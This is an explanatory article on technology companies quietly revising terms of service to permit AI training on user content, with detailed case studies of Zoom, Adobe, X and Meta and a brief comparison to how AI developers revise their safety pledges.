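# Silent changes to technology companies' terms of service, the backlash and regulation that followed, and what they suggest for checking AI safety pledges

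## What counts as a silent change to terms of service?

A silent change is a change to a published text that the company does not bring to the attention of the people it affects. Terms of service and privacy policies are both texts that companies write themselves, post on their own websites and revise from time to time. Terms of service, which many companies call "terms of use", are the contract a company sets for using its website, app or other service. They cover what users may do, what the company may do with the material users upload, and how the two sides settle disputes. A privacy policy states what personal data a company collects and what it does with that data. Since 2023, several technology companies have revised these texts to gain rights to train artificial intelligence (AI) on what users upload. Some announced the revision, and others made it silently.

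A company's privacy policy is not always part of its contract with users. The social network X, formerly Twitter, includes it, as the terms attached to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) show. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does not, according to *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), which examined the terms of six generative AI services. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) traced the rules on chat data at six American AI developers and found OpenAI relying on at least six separate policies, so a change can easily appear in a document that the user has never opened.

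Privacy policies in the United States rest on notice and consent, the idea that a company posts a description of its practices and consumers read it and decide whether to use the service. But in a 2017 Deloitte survey of 2,000 American consumers, 91% accepted legal terms without reading them, according to a February 2024 VentureBeat article on AI and terms of service.

### How a company changes a contract on its own

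Normally neither side can change a contract alone. Companies get around this with a modification clause in the original contract that reserves the right to change it later. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2018), the usual wording is that the company may modify the terms "at any time and without notice", that continued use counts as acceptance, and that users should visit the page periodically to see the current terms.

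For example, a user creates an account and so agrees to the first version of the terms, which contains a clause treating continued use as acceptance of later versions. Two years later the company posts a second version. The user opens the app the next morning to look at some photos, and the company treats that as agreement to the new text. Some companies add a re-acceptance prompt, which users must accept before they can keep using the service, but the typical clause does not require one.

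*Sneak in Contracts* (Becher and Benoliel, 2021) examined the contracts of 500 of the most popular American websites that bind users when they sign up. According to Hila Keren's review of the study in the legal journal Jotwell, 479 of the 500 contracts had a change-of-terms clause, and 472 explicitly let the company change the terms without users' agreement. Only 5% to 6% of the companies with such a clause promised to tell users that the terms had changed, and none promised to tell them what the change was.

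The AI services look better on this point. All six sets of terms that Pandit and colleagues read in November 2025 gave users 30 days' notice of new terms, during which they could accept them or leave. European consumer law may partly explain the difference, since the researchers read the terms as a consumer in the European Union would. However, all six companies reserved the right to change the service itself without notice.

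Many companies promise notice only of material changes, meaning changes likely to affect a reader's decisions rather than corrections of form. X Corp. promises in its terms to "try to notify" users of material revisions. The weakness of such promises is that the company decides what is material before any user has seen the text.

Users can refuse a change only by leaving, which may achieve less than they expect. X's terms still apply after a user closes an account, including the section granting the company rights over the user's posts. Judges have lately been less willing to assume that the usual process binds users to terms they never saw, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

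### The content licence

Most of these disputes centre on the content licence, a clause under which users keep ownership of their content but permit the company to use it for stated purposes. Some such clause is unavoidable, because copyright in a photo normally belongs to the person who took it, and others need permission to copy it. A photo-sharing site makes copies when it stores the file on its servers, creates a thumbnail for the album page, and sends the picture to each viewer's screen. Without a licence, the site might infringe copyright each time it displayed a user's picture. PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* records that the software company Adobe made the same point about thumbnails when it defended its own terms in 2024.

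Now suppose the licence lets the site copy photos "to operate the service", and the company adds "and to train machine learning models". This changes only the purposes for which the company may copy the picture, and the photographer still owns it. But the company can now use it to train a system that generates pictures, a use the photographer may never have considered when uploading it.

X made an edit of this kind in November 2024. Under the earlier licence, users let the company use their posts to "provide, promote, and improve the Services". The comparison of old and new text that X Corp. filed with California's attorney general shows two relevant insertions. One extends the licence to "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models, whether generative or another type". The other adds "for any purpose" after the list of things X may do with a post. Read on its own,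 the second insertion is broader, though it is much easier to miss. A user-made comparison, Diffchecker's *X Terms of Service Difference Sept 2023 and Nov 2024*, counts 36 removals and 56 additions between the two versions.

Whether X gained a new right is debatable. A company could argue that training a model was always a way to "improve the Services" and that the new wording only makes this explicit. Katie Gardner, a partner at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, told VentureBeat that many AI-related updates are clarifications of this kind, and that if the video-call company Zoom had changed its terms quietly in 2023, it was probably because the change was not material. That reading is plausible as contract law, but it fits less well with a definition of "material" based on readers' decisions, because a user who accepted the word "improve" might well have left after reading "train".

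### Four degrees of silence

Silence comes in degrees, and they call for different kinds of checking.

In the most extreme case, a company changes or deletes a text without updating the date, keeping a public copy of the old version, or announcing the change. Only someone who had saved the old version could show that anything had changed. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of AI companion platforms' policies, found that most of the platforms offered no access to earlier versions.

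A company may instead post the new text and change only the date at the top. The same study gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Under its terms, updating the "Effective Date" is sufficient notice for users worldwide, and the company has no duty to email anyone. Grok was also the only platform in the study with an archive of previous terms, so users could find out exactly what had changed, but only if they checked without being prompted.

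A company can also announce new terms but leave out the important change. X publicised its 2024 revision with a summary posted a month ahead, a banner across its terms pages and an in-app prompt linking to the summary. In the summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2024), X announced that lawsuits would move to Texas and that it had added language on AI training to its privacy policy. The only licence it mentioned was the one it grants users to run its software. It left out the wider licence that users grant to X and a new one-year deadline for bringing claims. Still, anyone who read the summary would have learned that X trains AI on what users share. X updated the summary on November 19, four days after the new terms took effect, without listing what it had changed, so users may have seen somewhat different wording in October.

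The last kind of silent change is one that the company announces but describes misleadingly. For example, a company might give itself the right to sell users' photos as training data and announce that it has "made our terms easier to read". Real cases are seldom so clear, particularly when a company says it is "clarifying" its terms. That description is accurate if the old text already gave the company the right in question and misleading if it did not, and people can disagree in good faith about whether a phrase as loose as "improve the Services" gave it that right.

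A misleading notice may do more harm than no notice, although it is the least silent of the four. A reassuring summary gives users a reason not to check the new terms, which they might have done if they had heard nothing. It is easier to catch, though, because anyone can compare the company's published summary with the terms.

### Old uploads and new ones

How much a change matters also depends on which content it covers. A prospective change covers only what users hand over after it takes effect, while a retroactive change extends to what they handed over under the earlier text. For example, a photographer might have 10,000 pictures on a site when the company adds AI training to the licence. The photographer can avoid a prospective change by no longer uploading. A retroactive change would let the company train on all 10,000 pictures, which were uploaded years before the photographer could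 have known to withhold them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, addressed silent changes in a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*. It wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using consumers' data for AI training and inform them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

A promise not to apply changes retroactively may not protect content that users have already posted. X Corp. states in its terms that changes "will not be retroactive", but users grant the licence by "submitting, posting or displaying" content, and a photo posted in 2015 may still be on display today. The terms do not settle whether a new licence would cover that photo. X could argue that it would, because the owner has left the photo up, while a user could answer that this would make the change retroactive.

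### What the text permits and what the company does

A change in the text is not the same thing as a change in conduct, and the two can come apart in either direction.

In July 2025 customers of the file-transfer service WeTransfer discovered new terms that let the company use their files to improve machine learning models for content moderation. Illustrators and actors wrote that they were thinking of moving to other services, which is good evidence that the change was material. A WeTransfer spokeswoman replied that the company used no AI on customers' files and had only wanted to allow for the possibility, as BBC News reported in *WeTransfer says files not used to train AI after backlash*. WeTransfer then rewrote the clause to cover "operating, developing, and improving the Service". The new clause didn't mention machine learning, but "improving" is broad enough that it could still cover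 it, so customers had to rely mainly on the spokeswoman's statement.

LinkedIn, by contrast, changed its practice before its terms. In September 2024 members noticed a setting which showed that the company was already using their data to improve its generative AI. The company told reporters that it would update its terms "shortly", according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn Is Training AI on User Data Before Updating Its Terms*. Fortune (2024) reported that LinkedIn had opted in hundreds of millions of users outside the European Union and the United Kingdom without specifically telling them. LinkedIn later reported, in a filing with California's attorney general, that it had added details on generative AI to its user agreement and updated its licence. X may have done the same, since Fortune dates X's use of posts for AI to July 2024, four months before X's licence mentioned training.

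Comparing versions of a company's terms shows what the company has given itself permission to do, and when. This method would have found nothing at LinkedIn when the practice began, and it would have pointed to a practice that WeTransfer denied having.

### Why these clauses became contentious in 2023

Broad licences and modification clauses are much older than the present dispute, but the material they cover has become more valuable because language models improve with more training text. King and colleagues describe developers who had already scraped as much English-language text from the web as they could, then turned to paid licences and to their own customers. All six developers in their study appeared to train on users' chats by default. For a company with millions of users, the cheapest new training text was often material it already held, under terms it could rewrite.

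The FTC described a potential conflict of interest between the companies' strong business reasons to turn user data into training data and their promises to protect that data. The companies could resolve the conflict by rewriting the promises, and avoid a backlash by doing so quietly.

Disputes soon followed. VentureBeat lists complaints in June 2023 from contributors to Adobe's stock-image library who had received no notice that Adobe was training on their work, a Google privacy policy update in July that covered training on public data, and the Zoom episode in August. Users have since become quick to suspect companies of training on their data, sometimes wrongly. BBC News notes that the file-storage company Dropbox had to deny in December 2023 that it was training on customers' files. New terms can still cause disputes three years later. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*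 (Tameez and Deck, 2026) reported that Meta had indefinitely delayed a set of commercial terms in November 2026.

### Safety pledges

AI developers can rewrite their safety pledges and safety frameworks alone, like terms of service. A safety pledge is a developer's public statement of what it will or will not do to limit the risks of its systems. A safety framework is a long document describing how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons, and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and keeps a web page about its voluntary commitments.

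AI companies' published commitments change too. In March 2025 the news site People of Color in Tech reported, in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, that Anthropic had deleted commitments it made in 2023 at the Biden administration's suggestion. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had spotted the deletion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company still intended to honour the commitments. Outsiders could confirm that the text was gone but, like WeTransfer's customers, had to trust that the company's practice had not changed. Anthropic later removed what the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described in its newsletter as a core safety commitment.

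Terms of service are only partly comparable to AI safety pledges. Users accept terms of service, at least formally, and can close their accounts if they dislike a new version. Nobody is asked to accept a safety pledge, and many of the people it is meant to protect have no account to close because they have never used the developer's products.

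## What happened when Zoom and Adobe changed their terms?

Zoom rewrote its terms of service twice in one week in August 2023, after users learned that the terms let it train AI on their calls. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, replaced its terms in June 2024, after users concluded that it meant to train its image generator, Firefly, on their work. Both companies denied doing what users feared, and both eventually added a statement about AI training to their terms. But users had a much better case against Zoom's wording than against Adobe's.

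### What Zoom added in March 2023

Zoom published a new version of its terms on March 31, 2023, replacing one dated February 1. The blog FunnyMonkey compared the two versions that August and found that Zoom had heavily rewritten the text, and that the wording on machine learning first appeared in the March version.

*Zoom ToS 8/7*, a comparison a user made on Diffchecker in August, contains the full text of the new section 10. That section divided the data passing through Zoom into two classes, with different rules for each.

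Section 10.2 covered "Service Generated Data", such as telemetry, usage data and diagnostic data. For a video call between a doctor and a patient, this would include how long the call lasted, what devices they used and when the video froze. Zoom owned this data outright, and customers consented to Zoom using it for any purpose the law allowed, including "training and tuning of algorithms and models".

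Section 10.4 covered "Customer Content", which meant what the doctor and patient said, showed and typed, any files they shared and any transcript Zoom made. Customers still owned this content, but they granted Zoom a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use it and to let other companies use it. The licence covered what Zoom needed to do to provide the service. It also covered other purposes, including product development, marketing, "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing" and improving Zoom's other products.

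The critics were right about the text because of that separate list. The wording on providing the service already allowed Zoom to carry and record calls. The list added further permissions, which applied whether or not the customer had switched on an AI feature or agreed to share anything.

The terms also didn't clearly separate the two classes. Section 10.2 let Zoom compile service-generated data "based on Customer Content", so a statistic drawn from what people said on a call might have counted as data that Zoom owned. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a legal advocacy group, called the wording on this data "extremely broad" in The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback* (2023).

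It is less clear when all this took effect. The version that critics read in August was dated July 27. Reims writes in *Zoom’s reversal after backlash over AI fiasco* that Zoom updated the terms on March 31 but that they took effect on July 27. Zoom's own posts mention only changes in March and August. If Reims is right, Zoom had held the new rights for ten days when the story broke; otherwise, it may have held them for four months. Reims also relays reports that Zoom did not email users about the change.

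The text also doesn't show whether Zoom had started doing something new in March or had only updated its terms to match what it was already doing, a question FunnyMonkey raised.

### The first repair

The story broke on Sunday, August 6, when Alex Ivanovs, the lead editor of the technology site Stack Diary, published *Zoom’s updated Terms of Service permit training AI on user content* (2023). Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist at Harvard, shared it with 48,000 followers on Twitter and wrote that it was time to "retire" Zoom.

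Ivanovs traced the right to train on customer content mainly to section 10.2. This is slightly wrong, because that section excluded customer content by definition. The right was in section 10.4, which Ivanovs also quoted. SiliconANGLE's *Zoom clarifies its AI data collection practices* (2023) made the opposite mistake, reporting that the March change did not apply to video, audio or chat at all. That was a fair account of what Zoom said it was doing, but not of what section 10.4 allowed.

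Aparna Bawa, Zoom's chief operating officer, replied on the forum Hacker News the same evening. Bawa wrote that customers decided whether to turn on Zoom's new generative AI features and, separately, whether to share their content for product improvement. FunnyMonkey answered that this described the user interface, which Zoom could change without notice, and that Zoom should put the same assurance in its terms.

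On August 7 Zoom partly did so, by adding a 22-word sentence to section 10.4 that said it would not use "audio, video or chat Customer Content" to train its AI models "without your consent". The rest of the section, including the licence for machine learning, stayed the same. The new sentence didn't mention files and documents, which were also customer content. It didn't cover service-generated data either, as Gizmodo pointed out after finding no way in Zoom's settings to opt out of that part.

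Zoom defended the March text section by section in a blog post published with the change. It said it wanted service-generated data, for example, to work out when a region was busiest so it could balance the load on its data centres. It said it needed the licence in section 10.4 to record meetings, or to stream a webinar to YouTube when a customer asked. It also used machine learning to scan webinar invitations for spam and fraud, which meant software had to read what customers wrote.

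These are good examples, and a company offering such services does need some licence. They also show that "machine learning" in a contract doesn't have to mean training a chatbot. But they explain only part of the clause, because a spam filter doesn't require a licence for marketing or for improving Zoom's other products.

Zoom defended its practice more convincingly than the wording of its terms. It had two generative AI features on free trial, one that summarised meetings and one that drafted chat messages, and an account's owner or administrator had to switch them on. CIO Dive (2023) described one screen where customers could allow or refuse the use of their content for training, and another where they could change that choice later. Smita Hashim, Zoom's chief product officer, said that content shared in this way would not be used to train any third party's models. This does not prove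 that Zoom followed its own rules, but its account was specific enough to check, and the press coverage found nothing that contradicted it.

### Whose consent?

The August 7 sentence depended on the words "your consent", and the terms defined "you" as the person or organisation that accepts the agreement. On a call between a therapist and a patient, that is normally the therapist, who has the Zoom account. The patient may have joined by clicking a link without ever seeing the terms. So if the therapist agreed to share content for training, Zoom's terms allowed it to use the patient's words too.

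Zoom notified participants when its AI features were running, but Engadget's *Zoom reverses policy that allowed it to train AI on customer data* noted that they could only accept this or leave the meeting. Leaving is a poor option for an employee whose manager called the meeting, or for a patient who has waited a month for the appointment. FunnyMonkey thought this choice could be coercive, since hosts often have power over the people they invite.

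Section 9 of Zoom's terms made customers responsible for obtaining any consent that the law required from the people using the service through them. This arrangement is common in business software and makes some sense, because a hospital knows its patients and Zoom does not. But it works only if the hospital understands what it is asking patients to agree to. Safia Kazi of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, doubted that healthcare providers always would, and warned that they might share patients' information by accident.

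It was also unclear what counted as consent. Zoom's blog post showed a checkbox, but the contract didn't mention one. Brody pointed out that consent can sometimes mean agreeing to the terms of service. In that case, the new sentence would have protected nobody, because customers would have consented by accepting the contract.

Kazi also found confusion in how Zoom answered questions. When people asked how to refuse AI training, Zoom told them how to turn off its AI features. Wanting a meeting summary does not mean agreeing to let Zoom train a model on the meeting. Zoom's spokespeople described these as separate choices, but the blog post treated them as one.

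### The second repair

Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, called the episode a "process failure" in a LinkedIn post on August 8 and said the company would fix it, according to Ivanovs's timeline. Zoom replaced all of section 10 on August 11.

| | March 2023 text | After August 7 | After August 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, chats and files | Licence covers machine learning, AI and training | Same licence, but no training on audio, video or chat without "your consent" | Licence covers five permitted uses, and Zoom states that it does not train AI on communications |
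| Service-generated data | Zoom owns it and may use it for any lawful purpose, including AI training | No change | Zoom owns it, with no list of purposes |
| AI models covered by the limit | No limit | Zoom's own | Zoom's own and third parties' |

Zoom's new terms settled the argument about consent by ruling out AI training whether or not a host has agreed. Under them, the company "does not use" customers' audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or similar content to train AI models. The licence is still perpetual, a word Brody had objected to, but it now covers only a closed list of uses and no longer includes marketing, product development or machine learning.

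This seems to have changed Zoom's practices as well as its terms. On August 7, it still let customers choose to share content for training. Four days later, it said it used no customer content for training and revised the notices in its product to match. Zoom (2023) presented the new terms as a way to "further confirm" its position, which understates the change.

Some gaps remain. One of the five permitted uses is any use "in accordance with our Privacy Statement", which Zoom can revise separately. Deleting the AI wording from the clause on service-generated data probably made little practical difference, since Zoom still owns that data and an owner doesn't normally need a contract's permission to use it. The phrase "does not use" is also in the present tense. A customer could reasonably treat it as a commitment for as long as the text stands, but "will not use" would have been clearer.

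Still, the new text has lasted. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that monitors companies' policies, shows that Zoom's terms still carried the date August 11, 2023 three years later. Zoom has apparently made at least one edit under that date, because the terms now name the company as Zoom Communications, while the text of August 7, 2023 named it as Zoom Video Communications. The edit is minor, but it means that the date at the top is not a reliable sign that a text is unchanged.

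### What Adobe changed in February 2024

Adobe's edit was much smaller. Too Long Didn't Read's *Adobe General Terms of Use* (2022), a page from a website that compares versions of companies' terms, gives the earlier wording of section 2.2, on Adobe's access to users' content. The section said Adobe would "only access, view, or listen to your Content" in limited ways and as the law permitted. Its examples included answering support requests, dealing with fraud or security problems, and enforcing the terms.

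On February 17, 2024, Adobe changed this to read that it "may access, view, or listen to" users' content "through both automated and manual methods, but only in limited ways". The examples and the reference to the law stayed the same, but the restriction moved from the start of the sentence to the end, and the sentence now opened with a permission.

"Automated" here meant software scanning files, and "manual" meant a person looking at them. In section 4.1, which a June 2024 VentureBeat article quoted, Adobe said it might use either method to screen uploads for illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, and for abuse such as spam. It added that it did not review everything users uploaded.

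Adobe called the edit a clarification, which is mostly fair as a description of the text. The old wording already let the company "view" content, which suggests that a person might look at it. But Adobe's practice had also changed. In its June 6 blog post, the company said it had "added more human moderation" because of the growth of generative AI. An illustrator working on an unreleased film under a confidentiality agreement might well want to know that Adobe's staff had become more likely to open flagged files, even if Adobe never used those files to train AI.

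Hardly anyone noticed Adobe's change in February. Its terms at the time let it give notice of changes by revising the date at the top, with further notice only "in some cases", so Adobe had done what its contract required.

### The prompt

In early June, Adobe began asking customers to re-accept its terms when they opened its apps. *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash* (Thacker, 2024) reports that for many of them, this was the first sign that Adobe could access their content.

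The prompt listed three changes. The first, which caused the trouble, was that Adobe had "clarified that we may access your content through both automated and manual methods". Adobe gave "content review" as an example and pointed to two sections of the terms, but did not explain there what content review was, which files it covered or who would look at them. The other two changes shortened the period for settling disputes informally from 60 days to 30 and modified Adobe's right to delete content from inactive accounts. Customers who closed the window could not keep using the software they were paying for.

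Sam Santala, a concept artist for video games, complained that Adobe was claiming full access to work covered by confidentiality agreements, and threatened to switch to a rival. The film director Duncan Jones criticised the terms on X and later deleted the post. A commenter quoted by Thacker thought the prompt meant that Adobe could now spy on every project its users were working on.

A re-acceptance prompt is about the strongest notice a company can give, since nobody can use the product without seeing it. Adobe had the disadvantages of both silence and notice, because it changed its terms without telling users and then announced the change through such a prompt without explaining its purpose. Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief strategy officer, conceded on X that the summary was badly worded, according to TechSpot (2024).

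### Why users thought of Firefly

Neither the prompt nor section 2.2 mentioned Firefly or generative AI. But users who followed the prompt to section 2.2 found another sentence, after the examples, that let Adobe's automated systems analyse their content "using techniques such as machine learning in order to improve our Services and Software".

It's easy to see why they thought the terms let Adobe train Firefly on customers' pictures. Firefly, Adobe's image generator, was one of its services and was built into Photoshop, so training it on those pictures would be using machine learning to improve Adobe's services. Adobe had also trained Firefly on the work of contributors to its stock-image library, who had already complained that nobody told them.

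Some users also objected to the content licence. Sasha Yanshin, a YouTuber and longtime subscriber, cancelled over a "worldwide royalty-free licence" to reproduce and display customers' work. Belsky replied that the clause had been there for more than a decade and that any company hosting users' files in the cloud needs one like it. Adobe was right that cloud hosting requires such a clause, for the reasons that apply to content licences generally.

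The sentence on machine learning was not new either. It was already in the Adobe terms that took effect in April 2020, before Firefly existed. TechSpot judged the February 2024 text "not significantly different" from the previous version, and a comparison of the two supports that. The February update therefore gave Adobe no new right to train on customers' content.

That answers the accusation that Adobe had slipped in a new right, but it doesn't show that users had nothing to worry about. When Adobe wrote the sentence, "improving our services" by machine learning would have suggested better selection tools. Once the company had an image generator, the same words could cover a use that customers hadn't had in mind when they agreed to them.

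Taken literally, the old sentence may have permitted Adobe to train Firefly on users' pictures. But Adobe had restricted its access to "limited ways", and its examples were support, security and enforcement, which are nothing like training an image generator on every uploaded picture. A lawyer could have argued either side, and customers could not tell which reading Adobe preferred.

### Adobe's replies and the new terms

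Adobe was slow to address AI training. Its first statement said that the policy had been in place for many years, that the company needed access to content for features such as removing a picture's background, and that it did not look at files stored only on a user's device. The statement did not mention training AI. In *Adobe has clarified controversial shrinkwrap license terms*, AppleInsider complained that it had sent Adobe questions on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday of that week without getting a reply.

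The blog post of Thursday, June 6 was more useful. In it, Adobe showed the old and new wording side by side, called the prompt a "routine re-acceptance", and said that it did not train Firefly on customer content and would never assume ownership of customers' work. AppleInsider called the Firefly promise "oddly specific" because it left open whether Adobe might use the content for other models or license it to other companies. Adobe also repeated that it needed a licence for "operating or improving" its software, even though "improving" was the word that had worried people.

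Belsky and Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, went further in a June 10 post, which PetaPixel's *Adobe Revising Terms of Use to Clarify Content Licensing, AI, and Privacy* (2024) reported. They promised revised terms by June 18 and wrote that Adobe had never trained generative AI on customer content and had not been considering it when it updated the terms. Adobe has maintained this since, apart from its standing exception for pictures that people submit to Adobe Stock. Outsiders can't inspect Firefly's training data, so they have to take Adobe's word for this, but neither AppleInsider nor TechSpot, which both criticized the company, reported any evidence against it.

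Adobe's June 18 terms, reproduced in Too Long Didn't Read's *Adobe General Terms of Use* (2025), made these statements part of its contract with users. The central line is "We will not use your Local or Cloud Content to train generative AI models", again with the exception for Adobe Stock. Local content is what users keep on their own machines, and cloud content is what they upload or make with Adobe's online services.

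The new section also lets Adobe's staff look at a cloud file only when the user asks for help, when the user has made it public, when it has been flagged as illegal or abusive, or when the user has joined a testing or product improvement programme. Nobody at Adobe reviews local files. The dispute might have been much smaller if the prompt in early June had included those few lines.

Adobe also now promises to notify users of "any important changes" to its terms, though it still decides which changes are important. Previously, it could give notice just by updating the date at the top of the page.

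Users gained only limited protection. The bar applies to generative AI, not to machine learning in general. Thacker explains that Adobe still analyses cloud content to improve its products and make recommendations unless users opt out, which users of beta software cannot do. Adobe also placed plain-language summaries in grey boxes beside the clauses. These summaries are not legally binding, although the binding text on AI training matches them.

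Belsky maintained that the new terms changed nothing in substance. *Adobe updated terms of service wont train ai on work* reproduces an interview in which The Verge asked Belsky about the ban on training. Belsky answered, "We always made that very clear, but we never explicitly said that." Those two claims are hard to reconcile. A company can drop an internal policy without its customers knowing if it has never put that policy in writing for them. After June 18, Adobe would have to edit its contract before dropping the ban.

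Adobe has not done so yet. The terms that Adobe (2025) published on October 3, 2025 still contain the ban, in the sections on access and licences. They also still open with a notice, first posted about sixteen months earlier, that Adobe will introduce its updated terms "over the next several weeks".

### How alike were the two cases?

Zoom and Adobe each tried to end the dispute with a blog post, but users did not accept it. FunnyMonkey told Zoom that a screenshot of a settings page guaranteed nothing, and Yanshin told Adobe that the terms were, legally, "the only thing that matters". The companies' assurances were easy to make and meant little until both wrote them into the contract.

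The contracts themselves were very different, though. Zoom had added AI training to the purposes for which it could use customers' calls, and users who read section 10.4 literally understood it correctly. Lawyer Katie Gardner suggested that Zoom probably kept quiet because the change was not material, but that is hard to reconcile with the clause. Adobe had added no such purpose. Its users were reacting to a loosely worded sentence that was at least four years old, which they read for the first time because a prompt had alarmed them. Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024) described the changes that caused the uproar as "largely unrelated" to AI training.

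Adobe had the better defence on substance, because it could say both that it was not training on customers' work and that it had never meant to claim the right to do so. Zoom could say only that it wasn't using the right it had given itself. But Zoom responded faster. It completely rewrote its terms within five days of the first article, and it conceded early that something had gone wrong inside the company. Adobe spent most of its first week explaining that nothing had changed, which did not help even though it was nearly true.

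The disputes also left customers with narrower terms than before anyone complained. Zoom's customers mostly regained what they had lost in March. Adobe's customers ended up better off, because the loose sentence on machine learning had been in force for years and would probably have stayed if the prompt had been better written. PetaPixel thought it unusual for a company to list in a binding document what it does not do.

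Both companies kept their modification clauses, so a later version of the terms could drop either promise.

### Did the disputes cost the companies anything?

People were clearly angry, but there is very little evidence that they left in large numbers. TechSpot wrote that cancellations hurt Adobe most, but it named only one person who had cancelled and gave no figures. AppleInsider received many emails from readers who said they had switched to other software for good. Most of these readers also listed several other complaints about Adobe, so it is hard to say how many left because of the terms.

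Adobe's pricing would have hidden some of the effect. TechSpot reported that Adobe charged a 50% fee for cancelling an annual subscription, so unhappy customers might have waited months for their plans to run out. Serif, which makes the rival Affinity programs, announced a half-price sale during the dispute (Notebookcheck, 2024). The sale suggests that Serif saw an opening, but it doesn't show how many customers Serif won over.

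Distrust of Adobe continued for at least a few days after the new terms came out. On June 20, Thacker counted more than 500 replies to Adobe's announcement on X. Most were negative, and some came from users who didn't believe the company. But the US Department of Justice had sued Adobe over its subscription practices that same week, which probably added to the hostility.

There is even less evidence for Zoom. Coleman's call to abandon the service spread widely, but that doesn't show how many people cancelled their accounts. Zoom was also less exposed than the headlines suggested. It said that the disputed terms typically covered customers who signed up online, and that companies, schools and healthcare providers buying directly from it had separate contracts. CIO Dive reported that enterprise customers accounted for 57% of Zoom's revenue in the first quarter of its 2024 financial year, a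 quarter that ended a few months before the dispute. If most of those customers had their own contracts, the clause that caused the outcry did not apply to the larger part of Zoom's business.

Testing whether the disputes did lasting commercial harm would require monthly cancellation figures from before and after each one, preferably with the reasons customers gave for leaving. Total revenue would be a poor substitute because it also depends on prices, new products and contracts signed long before. The public evidence doesn't prove lasting harm to either company, though it is possible in Adobe's case.

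## What happened when Meta and Etsy announced AI clauses in advance?

Zoom's and Adobe's users found the wording they objected to only after it had taken effect. In late 2026, two companies published AI clauses before they took effect. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, posted a preview of new terms for business accounts, due to take effect on October 30. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, published new terms on October 26 that take effect on December 16. Meta shelved its terms after publishers, courts and a British regulator intervened. Etsy added a promise about copycat products but kept the right to train AI on what sellers upload.

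### What Meta's terms allowed

Meta's commercial terms cover the accounts that businesses use to manage pages, run advertisements and send marketing messages. In the new version, account holders authorised Meta to use "web scrapers, bots, robots, spiders, crawlers" and similar software, which visits web pages and copies their content, on any website "associated with your products or services". Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the clause, which also covered pages that other people made available through Meta's services. Meta may therefore have been allowed to scrape a page because a reader had shared a link to it.

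Unlike an ordinary content licence, which covers what users upload, this clause covered material that a business had kept on its own website. If a local newspaper had posted ten headlines a day to its Facebook page, Meta could have copied every article in the paper's archive.

The terms also let Meta create "test credentials", which are its own accounts for logging in to a website. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, a trade group of more than 2,000 American publishers, warned in the group's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) that Meta could use these accounts to get past registration walls. Meta declined to tell reporters whether it would also use them to get past paywalls.

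Another sentence allowed Meta to use the copies to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products, which include the chatbot Meta AI.

A business that objected had to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes". Continued use counted as acceptance. Publishers also had to cover Meta against third-party claims over the content. If a photo agency sued Meta over a picture on a newspaper's site, for example, the newspaper might have had to pay.

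### The first rewording

Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based news site about journalism, reported on the terms on October 15, fifteen days before they were due to take effect. According to a passage quoted in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026), three legal experts who read the terms at Nieman Lab's request thought Meta could use them to argue that it was allowed to scrape news sites and train AI on the content. Heer saw no way for businesses to opt out except by deleting their accounts.

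Meta changed the wording almost immediately, but accounts of the edit conflict. Tameez reports that on October 16 Meta removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products". Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that on October 17 Meta removed the whole sentence about use. Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, reports that Meta removed "train" after postponing the terms to November.

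In a letter dated October 22, Coffey quoted the narrower wording but still gave October 30 as the effective date, so Meta must have changed the wording before it moved the date. Coffey also still objected to a sentence about use, so Meta had probably replaced the old sentence with a new one, and The Verge described the same edit as a removal. *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Nieman Lab report that the revision went up on Friday afternoon. That Friday was October 16.

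Removing the word restricted Meta less than it might seem. Meta could still crawl the same websites and use what it found to "develop" and "improve" its advertising and business products, which it did not define. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, told Nieman Lab that the phrase was "still broad enough to drive a truck through". A tool that writes advertisements is presumably an advertising product, and developing one may well involve training a model. WeTransfer had made a similar edit in July 2025, when it removed "machine learning" from its new terms but kept "improving".

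Still, Meta did give up some freedom. It could have trained a general chatbot on a newspaper's archive under the first version, but under the second it would have had to explain how the chatbot was an advertising or business product.

### What Meta said the clauses were for

Meta said it had consolidated its existing crawling terms and that the update changed nothing. It said the terms "only applied to our ads and business products" and were "not about scraping news sites".

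The clause could have an innocent purpose. A shoe shop that advertises on Instagram may want Meta to fetch current prices and pictures from its website, and Meta was updating its terms for product catalogues at the same time. Coffey accepted that publishers generally have to let in Meta's advertising crawler for their advertisements to work. As with Adobe's licence, some permission of this kind is probably necessary.

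But fetching shoe prices doesn't require permission to copy any page a user shares, or to do research on a newspaper's archive. If that was all Meta wanted to do, it could have written a narrower clause.

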